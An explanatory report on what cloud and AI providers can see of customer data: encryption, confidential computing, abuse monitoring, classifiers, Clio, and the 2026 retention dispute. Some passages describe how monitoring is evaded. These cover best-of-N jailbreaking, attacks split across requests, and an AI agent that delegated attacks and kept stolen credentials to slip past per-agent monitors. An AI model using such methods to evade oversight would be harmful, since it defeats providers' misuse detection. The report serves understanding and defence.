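Project Nimbus appears to have gone much further. In 2021 Google and Amazon won this contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. In May 2025 *The Intercept* reported on an internal Google document written before the company signed. According to the document, Google would see very little of how Israel used the services, and could not restrict under the contract what kinds of information the government moved to the cloud. The document also warned that the tender might limit Google's ability to respond to harmful uses,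 because the customer could use the services for anything it could lawfully do.

In October 2025, *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the contract also forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or withdrawing service from Israeli government bodies, even if those bodies break the companies' standard terms. Google has maintained that its Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check how its clauses interact.

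Under its standard terms, Google could review a customer's data on suspicion, and could suspend the customer even without a review. The reported terms would remove both of these powers, which matter most to enforcement. If the reports are right, Google was unlikely to see what Israel was doing and had no contractual right to cut off service if it found out some other way. Google knew this before it signed, so it accepted the lack of visibility as a condition of the sale.

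### "We cannot see"

When a company says it "cannot see" what a customer is doing with ordinary cloud storage, it often means it has promised not to look. Smith wrote that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from information the newspaper's sources had. He was describing a limit on what Microsoft was allowed to access, since a commitment is only needed where access would otherwise be possible.

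Providers have usually agreed not to look except in certain circumstances, which vary by provider. Google's exceptions include investigating a possible breach of its rules. AWS's exceptions cover running the service and obeying the law, but it is unclear whether they also cover investigating possible rule violations. Microsoft allows software to look for violations on its AI services, even where its addendum gives staff no express right to do so.

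A provider that has only agreed not to look at customers' data could try to enforce its rules by asking for a wider exception when a contract comes up for renewal, or by asking a customer for permission to inspect particular files. Neither would help if the customer held the only key to the data.

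## What do encryption and confidential computing hide?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Whether it hides a record from a cloud provider depends on who controls the key and what the provider must do with the record. Suppose the contractor in the earlier example uploads a recorded phone call to AWS, stores it there, and later has software transcribe it and an AI model translate the transcript.

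### Sending the recording

While the recording travels to AWS, encryption in transit protects it from anyone listening on the network. The usual method is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which web browsers also use. For example, OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* to use TLS 1.2 or higher for data moving between it and its customers. This protects prompts from outsiders but not from OpenAI, whose machines decrypt them on arrival.

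Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design paper for the company's cloud AI service, describes how data can leak by accident once it is decrypted. TLS encryption may end at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. If engineers turn on extra logging there to trace a fault, they may record thousands of users' requests.

### Storing it

Encryption at rest prevents a thief who steals the disk from reading the stored recording. A cloud service can encrypt a file with a "data key" and then encrypt the data key with a master key. Anyone who wants to open the file must be able to use the master key, and there are three main ways to control that key.

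The simplest arrangement is for the provider to manage the key. With what AWS calls an "AWS owned key", the service that encrypts the data has sole control of the key, and the contractor cannot see a log of its use.

With a customer-managed key, the contractor decides who may use the key and can log each use. The key normally stays in hardware that AWS owns, and AWS's software can use it to decrypt the recording whenever the contractor's settings permit. OpenAI also lets business customers control a key, which they keep with a cloud company. If a customer withdraws the key, OpenAI may still have access for up to an hour because its systems hold temporary copies of some keys. ChatGPT Enterprise users then lose their earlier conversations, and developers who build on OpenAI's models lose access to stored responses and any models they have customised.

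The third option is to keep the key outside the provider's systems. AWS's *External key stores* explains that whenever AWS needs to use the key, it must send a request to software that the customer runs, and that software can refuse. AWS also adds a layer of encryption with its own key, so neither side can decrypt the protected material alone. AWS advises most customers against this arrangement because a fault or delay in the customer's system can make the data unavailable.

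| Who manages the key | Who could read the stored recording | If the customer withdraws the key |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider's software, and any staff whom the provider's controls let in | The customer has no key to withdraw |
| The customer, in the provider's hardware | The provider's software, when the customer's settings permit | The provider's services can no longer open the recording, perhaps after a short delay |
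| The customer, outside the provider's systems | The provider's software, when the customer's system approves the request | Nobody can open it until the customer reconnects the key, or ever again if the customer destroys it; temporary copies of data keys may work for a while |

Even with an external key, an AWS storage service must receive the recording in readable form to encrypt it, and it decrypts the file again each time the contractor's application opens it. To avoid this, the contractor must encrypt the recording before uploading it and keep the key. AWS can then store the file and return it on request, but can do little else with it.

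A customer that learns its provider is investigating it could withdraw the encryption key. If the customer held the key outside the provider's systems, it could also destroy the evidence permanently. The provider could still suspend the account.

### Using it

Ordinary encryption scrambles data, so a hosted service must decrypt it before processing it. Transcription software needs the sound of the call, a search engine needs the words, and an AI model computes on numbers that represent the words. Apple gives this need to decrypt as the reason that cloud AI cannot use end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating have the keys.

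While the server processes a prompt, the prompt and the response are in its memory in readable form. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to one chipmaker's protections, points out that the hypervisor on an ordinary virtual machine has complete access to that memory. Providers use background checks and access audits to limit what their employees can do, but these measures don't reduce the machine's capacity to expose the data.

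### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data from the machine's operator during processing. In AMD's version, the contractor's recording would go through three steps:

1. *Protected memory.* A security processor inside the chip creates a key for the contractor's virtual machine. The chip encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never receives the key, and the hardware detects any attempt by the hypervisor to alter the memory.
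2. *Attestation.* The security processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine starts with and signs a report containing it. The contractor checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip and that the fingerprint matches software it has approved.
3. *Key release.* If both checks succeed, the contractor's key system sends the virtual machine the key to the recording. If someone has changed the software, the fingerprint will be different and the contractor can withhold the key.

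The contractor no longer has to trust AWS's hypervisor or the staff who run it, but it still has to trust AMD and the approved software. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so if the transcription program had a flaw that sent transcripts to an unprotected log, its fingerprint would still match. The contractor could also approve software that includes an automated misuse check.

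Confidential computing leaves the provider in control of the machine. Asad and colleagues note that the hypervisor still determines when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, can observe the timing of its operations, and can shut it down at any time. The provider can therefore still cut a customer off, even though confidential computing limits its ability to investigate them.

### AWS Nitro

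AWS bases its protection on giving its employees no way to access customer data. Its modern rented servers run on Nitro, a combination of hardware and a small hypervisor. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Employees maintain the servers through a limited set of logged and audited commands, none of which gives access to customer data. By contrast, Google's cryptocurrency-mining detector reads virtual machines' memory from the hypervisor.

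AWS applies this protection automatically and calls it confidential computing, but customers who want attestation must use additional features. Because AWS designs and operates Nitro, customers rely heavily on AWS's account of it. Some outside evidence comes from a review of Nitro's design that AWS commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, which Redford (2023) introduces in *Public Report*. AWS (2026) reports that the reviewers affirmed all of its security claims and that its service terms make the restrictions on employees legally binding.

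Nitro's restrictions apply to people who operate the servers. If the contractor installs its own transcription program on a rented server, the restrictions should prevent AWS's employees from accessing the recording. If the contractor buys transcription as a managed service, AWS's own software has to process the recording, and the terms of the service determine what that software may keep.

### Confidential GPUs

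Recent Nvidia GPUs, which can run AI models, support confidential computing. In this mode, the hardware encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after successful attestation.

Recent tests give different estimates of how much confidential computing slows a model down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared performance with protection on and off, using a single GPU in Google's cloud. The GPU produced 17.7% more text per second with protection off than with it on for a small model, and 21.1% more for a larger one. Turning protection on also made answers take 22% to 28% longer to begin.

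Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a newer generation of chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and found that confidential computing reduced performance by only 1% to 3% with well-configured software. The loss could be 30% to 40% with standard software, and it was 10% to 13% when training a model on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, but they ran each comparison on the same machine and changed only whether the protection was on.

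Most of the delay comes from the link between the GPU and the virtual machine. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a protected GPU multiplies matrices, the main work of an AI model, at 99.8% of its normal speed, and traced the losses to this link. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent over it took about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, sending them separately made each step take 2.4 times as long, while bundling them added only 4%. The slowdown therefore depends partly on how well engineers adapt their software, and it is becoming a weaker reason for AI companies not to offer confidential computing.

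### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It combines confidential computing with limits on what Apple's own software can record.

Before sending a request, the user's device checks the attestation of a small group of servers. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it, and only if their software matches a version in a public log. The load balancers that pass the request along cannot decrypt it. The server deletes the data after answering, and it has no remote login or general-purpose logging. Only performance measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave it. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check these claims.

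Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips. In June 2026 it announced it was extending the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps control of the software and maintains a tamper-evident list of every Google machine involved. For the most sensitive components, attestation relies on at least two independent hardware makers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

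Google supplies the building, electricity and servers for an AI service whose prompts it is not supposed to be able to read. Apple has also given up the ability to read them, so neither company could enforce a usage rule by having employees review prompts.

### Attackers with physical access

Confidential computing is meant to stop an operator from reading protected data, but it is weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's latest confidential computing products. Two other attacks disclosed that year worked only with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. If an attacker can fake an attestation report, a customer might release a key to a machine that doesn't protect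 it.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Intel does not claim its products withstand physical attacks of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it had no plans for a fix. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposed defence, notes that removing the underlying weakness would require changes to the processor itself, and stresses that these attacks require physical access to the machine.

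In a public cloud, the provider usually has physical access to the servers. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design treats the provider as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but relies on it not to tamper with the hardware. A provider is unlikely to attack its own servers to check for breaches of an acceptable use policy. But a customer worried about a government or a determined insider at the provider has more reason for concern.

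Apple's design accounts for physical attacks. The company photographs server components at high resolution during manufacturing and fits each server with a tamper switch. Because a device encrypts its request for only a few servers, and the load balancer cannot identify who sent it, someone who compromised one server could not easily use it to target a particular person.

### When staff need access

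Where a provider's employees can still access customer content, some services let the customer approve that access or see a record of it. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, if an engineer working on a fault needs to see customer data, Microsoft emails the customer, who can approve or reject the request. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

Microsoft says Lockbox does not apply to legal demands for data, or to engineers who see data by accident while fixing something else. It also does not apply in emergencies, including urgent work to "investigate a security or abuse incident". Microsoft describes such cases as rare and says most do not require access to customer data. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis firm, warns that Lockbox does not cover every Azure service.

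The exception for abuse means Microsoft would not always have to alert a customer it was investigating. The exception does not determine whether Microsoft's contract lets it open the files.

Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes two separate services. Access Approval lets customers authorise Google employees' requests to access their content, and Access Transparency logs access to that content. Customers who sign their approvals with their own encryption key can also see and control requests to use that key. But Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* states that no log entry appears if the law forbids Google to tell the customer, or for some queries that do not target a customer's data, such as one for the average size of records in a database shared by many customers.

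### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would let a hosted model answer a prompt without decrypting it. The customer encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The server computes on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer, which only the customer can read. The customer would not have to trust the chipmaker to keep the prompt secret.

The method is slow because the encrypted data are bulky and the server can do only a few kinds of operation on them, mainly addition and multiplication. The server must approximate other functions that a language model needs, such as division and exponentials, with long sums of products. After a limited number of multiplications in a row, it must also refresh the encrypted data with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

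Researchers often test the method on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds on one GPU of the same type. Using eight GPUs reduced it further to 25.3 seconds, a less than fourfold speedup.

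Those times cover only reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes much longer, because the model produces one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) generated each token in just under 100 seconds. At that speed, a 200-token answer (roughly 150 words) would take about five and a half hours. In Wang and colleagues' test of confidential computing, a model of similar size wrote about 25 tokens a second for each request, so the same answer would take eight seconds.

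Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster, and a customer might already accept the delay for a short, highly sensitive task. But the leading commercial models are far larger than Llama-3-8B, so confidential computing is currently the only practical way to hide prompts from the operator of a large hosted model.

### What stays visible

Even with fully homomorphic encryption, the server can observe the prompt's length and how long the calculation takes. Fan and colleagues treat both as public.

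Encrypting the contractor's recordings barely changes their size, so AWS can still measure the storage, traffic and machine time it charges for. It can also see when the contractor uses them. Both remain true with a confidential virtual machine. Using an external key gives AWS more usage metadata, because AWS receives a request each time one of its services needs the key and measures how long the customer's system takes to respond.

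Hiding a user's identity takes separate measures. Apple sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address. Each request carries a single-use credential that proves it is valid without identifying the user. These measures would be hard to copy for an ordinary cloud account, because the provider needs to know whom to bill and for how much usage.

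## What does an AI developer see when it hosts the model?

The company that hosts an AI model normally has each prompt and response in readable form while it processes the request. How much of this text the company checks and how long it keeps the text depend on the customer's terms.

### One request, from arrival to deletion

Suppose the contractor from the earlier examples has the transcript of a recorded phone call and wants it in English. It buys access to a model directly from OpenAI through an application programming interface (API), which lets the contractor's software send requests to OpenAI's. The request goes through five stages:

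1. *Arrival and checks.* The request carries a key that tells OpenAI which account sent it. Classifiers look for signs of forbidden use, and OpenAI scans any attached images or files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).
2. *Answer.* The model translates the transcript and OpenAI returns the translation.
3. *Logging.* OpenAI adds the exchange to an abuse monitoring log, a temporary store for detecting misuse. The log can contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' results.
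4. *Possible review.* If the results suggest a violation, the text is still there to examine.
5. *Deletion.* The log entry expires within 30 days.

OpenAI creates these logs by default. It may keep an entry for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

The log doesn't cover every service. OpenAI lists no abuse monitoring retention for its audio transcription service, so if the contractor had used it to transcribe the call, neither the recording nor the transcript would have stayed in the log. The transcript would have entered the log only when the contractor sent it to a text model for translation.

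OpenAI may hold a second copy for the customer's convenience. One of its main services stores responses for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.

### How reliable are the classifiers?

Classifiers can examine far more text than any human team, but they flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for studying conversations in bulk, looked for these mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A Claude model rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared its ratings with the classifiers' results.

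The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of similar conversations. But the classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Anthropic has had two years to improve its classifiers, so these figures may not describe the current ones.

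Better classifiers would not solve the contractor's case. A translated call between two relatives contains nothing forbidden, whoever recorded it and for whatever reason.

### When does a person read a prompt?

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and describes its review process in detail. Its classifiers rate the severity of any harmful content in each prompt and response. Filters can block content in real time, and another program looks for patterns across the customer's requests. According to Microsoft, the program gives a higher abuse score to a customer that produces a lot of severe content, or that repeatedly tries to "jailbreak" the model (trick it into ignoring its safety rules).

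If the contractor's requests looked suspicious, another AI model might examine a sample of them. The monitoring system doesn't store the prompts and responses examined this way. A Microsoft employee may read the material if the result of the automated review is too uncertain, or if automated review is unavailable.

Microsoft employees can open only prompts and responses that the system has flagged or that belong to a potentially abusive pattern. They look up individual requests by number from secured computers, and a team manager must approve each period of access. If the customer's service is in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are there too.

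Once the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

It is less clear how long Microsoft keeps the text. The company used to state that it stored all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Simon (2025) pointed out in a Microsoft forum question, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, that this statement had disappeared. The documentation now describes storing prompts and responses for human review but gives no time limit.

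### Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention

Some customers handle material that they cannot let a provider keep, such as medical records. OpenAI offers them two controls, both of which require its approval:

- *Modified Abuse Monitoring* keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs. The customer can still use features that store data, such as saved conversations.
- *Zero data retention (ZDR)* does the same and also prevents OpenAI's main text services from saving responses for later use.

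ZDR has exceptions. Some features, including file uploads and saved conversations, store content if the customer uses them. Under either control, OpenAI holds an image for manual review if its scan finds possible CSAM. In 2026 Anthropic began requiring retention for its most capable models. OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw these controls from particular customers for particular models.

Neither control covers what OpenAI calls "system data": account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and other records that contain no customer content. OpenAI also puts "structured output schemas" in this category. A schema is a template that lists the fields for the model to fill in. If the contractor's schema had fields for a caller's name, location and threat level, OpenAI could learn much more about the project from it than from the number of requests.

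A provider can still check each exchange under zero data retention (ZDR), because it has to process the text anyway. It can run a classifier, record the result and discard the text. Anthropic keeps classifier results from ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy, and may also keep the content where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring ends storage and human review of prompts, but AI models may still review them as they arrive.

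The provider can no longer reread past requests. Suppose 40 of the contractor's 4,000 requests received high scores. The provider could count them, but nobody could reread them to check whether they were only CVs. It also couldn't search last month's prompts after a newspaper reported that the contractor was working for an intelligence agency. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. If it sees signs of abuse, it may ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of losing access.

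Microsoft accepts applications only from customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. Approved customers can check in their Azure settings that content logging is off, but they have to trust that the setting reflects what Microsoft's systems do.

### Who sees the content on a cloud marketplace?

A customer that buys a model through a cloud company may still send its prompts to the developer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that AWS customers can use Claude through Bedrock, where AWS processes the prompts, or through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes them.

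| What the customer buys | Who processes the prompts | Can the developer receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model from OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| An OpenAI model on Azure | Microsoft | No |
| An OpenAI or Claude model on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
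| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | For some models |

For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. It stores this traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically for violations of its own policies and OpenAI's, so OpenAI depends on AWS to enforce OpenAI's rules there. If AWS detects apparent CSAM in an image, it may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities.

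These arrangements can change quickly. In June 2026, customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and responses to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS has since stopped sharing this content and now handles any human review in-house.

Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service that offers AI models, and doesn't make prompts or responses available to OpenAI. But *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the Claude service, even when it runs on Azure's machines. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's safeguards can flag content for its staff to review, so the content can leave Azure. It also quoted someone whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

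A developer may learn who its customers are even if it receives no prompts. When Microsoft hosts another developer's model on a pay-per-use basis, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* allows the company to give that developer a customer's contact details and usage volume.

Google Cloud's logging rules depend on the model and the contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log prompts if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. It keeps the logged prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers that have negotiated a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

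Google applies stricter monitoring to other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models. It keeps a log of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to search the logs for abuse. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must also agree to share the content with Anthropic.

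Google does not encrypt any of these logs with the customer's own key. A customer can withdraw its key to lock Google out of its stored files, but not out of the abuse monitoring log. A customer that wants zero retention must take separate steps for each kind of storage, as Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains.

### Personal accounts

Developers generally keep more from personal chat accounts than from business customers. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete API prompts and responses within 30 days, with exceptions such as enforcing its usage policy. BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, a summary of published terms, says that since 2025 Anthropic has trained its models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and can keep those chats for up to five years. Anthropic does not train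 on API customers' data, and OpenAI does so only if the customer agrees.

If a ministry official pasted a confidential report into a personal Claude account instead of using the contractor's application, Anthropic might still have the report years later.

If a classifier flags a chat as breaking Anthropic's rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. In the fifth year, an investigator might therefore find a record that a violation probably occurred, but no text to check it against.

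### Studying use in aggregate

Abuse monitoring starts from a list of things to look for. Anthropic built Clio to find out what people do with Claude without having to know in advance, and without having employees read the conversations. For research, it works like this:

1. A small AI model summarises each conversation in a sentence or so, leaving out private details. One summary might be "the user asks for a translation of a phone call".
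2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes groups that reveal private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining groups into broader categories for analysts to explore.

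Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. They tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups.

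Anthropic promises never to use Clio to analyse a specific person's or customer's behaviour in research runs. When the company uses Clio to enforce its rules, it removes the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace a group back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see these results, and they may read conversations that appear to break the rules. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups alone.

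This helps detect misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation, and Anthropic has used it to find networks of accounts working together. If the contractor were sending thousands of family phone calls to Claude through Anthropic's API, a safety run might group them and prompt an employee to ask why. However, Anthropic runs Clio on only part of its API traffic and excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Clio is also poor at finding rare events, such as one person's attempt at something extremely dangerous.

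In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use the system, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, for the first time. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic gave them only the grouped results. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic also passes any groups of conversations that suggest violations to its enforcement team.

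The results depend heavily on how researchers phrase their questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. Its instructions for naming groups also favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, which can make safety problems look worse than they are.

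Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from Clio's summaries and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that its summaries could leak private details. Anthropic acknowledged this risk.

The 2026 studies used only conversations from Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans. They included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so they don't cover how governments, contractors or large companies use Claude through business accounts. The 2024 paper's published results left out the same customers.

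### Applications with unseen users

Many API customers are companies that build applications for other people to use. As with the ministry's officials in the earlier example, the AI developer may receive what thousands of people type but have only one account on record.

Mixing so many people's requests makes misuse harder to detect. Suppose an application has 10,000 users who each send ten requests a day, and ten of those users send only forbidden requests. Those ten account for 100 of the 100,000 daily requests. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the permitted requests would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, ten times the number of forbidden requests. If each of the ten had their own account, every request from those accounts would be forbidden, and the pattern would be obvious.

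The application's owner can help the provider tell users apart by attaching a code for each user to the requests. In 2024 Microsoft described a feature that uses these codes to rank users by how abusive their requests appear, whereas its ordinary abuse monitoring analyses all the requests to a customer's Azure service together. Microsoft advises against putting sensitive personal data in the code, so only the application's owner may be able to connect the code to a person.

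Contracts make the application's owner responsible for what its users do, so providers leave much of the policing to the owner. In its security advice, AWS tells customers to turn on logging for their applications, and it offers filters they can adjust to block unwanted topics. If AWS detects possible abuse and the customer doesn't answer its questions, it may suspend the customer's access.

In the example, a suspension would also cut off the 9,990 people who had done nothing wrong. The provider could instead ask the application's owner to find and remove the other ten, but this works only if the owner keeps adequate records and is willing to use them.

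## Can misuse be detected without the developer holding the records?

A classifier that checks requests one at a time can miss an attack spread over several requests. Suppose someone asks a hosted model about a weakness in a company's software, then a few days later, in a new conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Students and software engineers ask both kinds of question, so neither would get a high score. Together they might mean the person is preparing to break into the company's systems. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

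A detection system can connect two questions only if it has some record of the first when the second arrives. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer has discarded the first question by then. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers disagreed over who should keep that record.

### Why single requests are not enough

Suppose that one of 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker who asks both questions, and that 2% of the other accounts ask each one. Searching for the first question alone would lead an investigator to the attacker and about 200 innocent accounts. If innocent users who asked one question were no more likely to ask the other, searching for accounts that asked both would lead to the attacker and only about four innocent accounts. But security professionals often ask both questions, so the actual list would be longer.

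Other attacks rely on repetition. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request that the model should refuse, hoping that one will work. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 500 versions will succeed.

A developer could often detect this second attack without keeping any text, by counting the high classifier scores from each account. Anthropic already keeps such scores for ZDR customers. Counting scores wouldn't help with the two research questions, because both would score low. The developer could instead keep a label for each request's topic, but it would have to know in advance which topics mattered. The more detailed the labels, the more they would reveal about the conversation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia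 points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

AI agents can make misuse harder to detect because they can divide up the work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that checked each agent's requests separately might have found only fragments of the operation.

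### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30-day retention to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities, for example in cybersecurity or scientific reasoning, substantially exceed those of earlier generations and make misuse more dangerous. The current list consists of versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable, which is generally available, and of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use.

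The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Customers with ZDR could keep it for older models, but they had to separate that work from their work on the newer ones. On Foundry, for example, they needed a second Azure subscription. Personal accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their chats.

Software checks the retained text by default. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. The reviewers cannot alter the log that records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

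### The case against keeping records

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an August 2026 analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

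CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates what the GDPR forbids when it reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the GDPR. The regulation lets processors store personal data on a customer's instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more cautiously calls such retention "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

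Customers also had practical objections, which Anthropic describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Strict rules govern who may read some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A bank or law firm may have trained and cleared its own staff to handle such material, but Anthropic's reviewers would be outsiders.

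Hackers might also steal retained records, or a court might demand them. In 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to their deletion promises where the law requires longer retention, so a similar order could extend retention well beyond 30 days.

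The DeepLearning.AI analysis also objects that Anthropic decides what counts as unsafe, and can therefore decide whose prompts its employees may read. It says large cloud companies, by contrast, would probably look at data only when a warrant or other legal process requires it. Google Cloud's standard terms give it a right to investigate, so this contrast is too generous to Google. But the analysis is right that customers can't easily predict what Anthropic will flag if they don't know its criteria.

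In reply to some of these objections, Anthropic says it did not introduce retention to train models on customers' data. In an August risk report, it acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but argued that retention was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Commercial advantage is an unlikely motive, since the company was risking sales. However, in its public explanation, Anthropic cites "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but does not say how many attacks the retained records helped it catch.

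### Moving the records to the customer

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions while the records remain on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the records itself, encrypted with the customer's keys. It planned to start rolling out PSP in September and publish a technical white paper that month.

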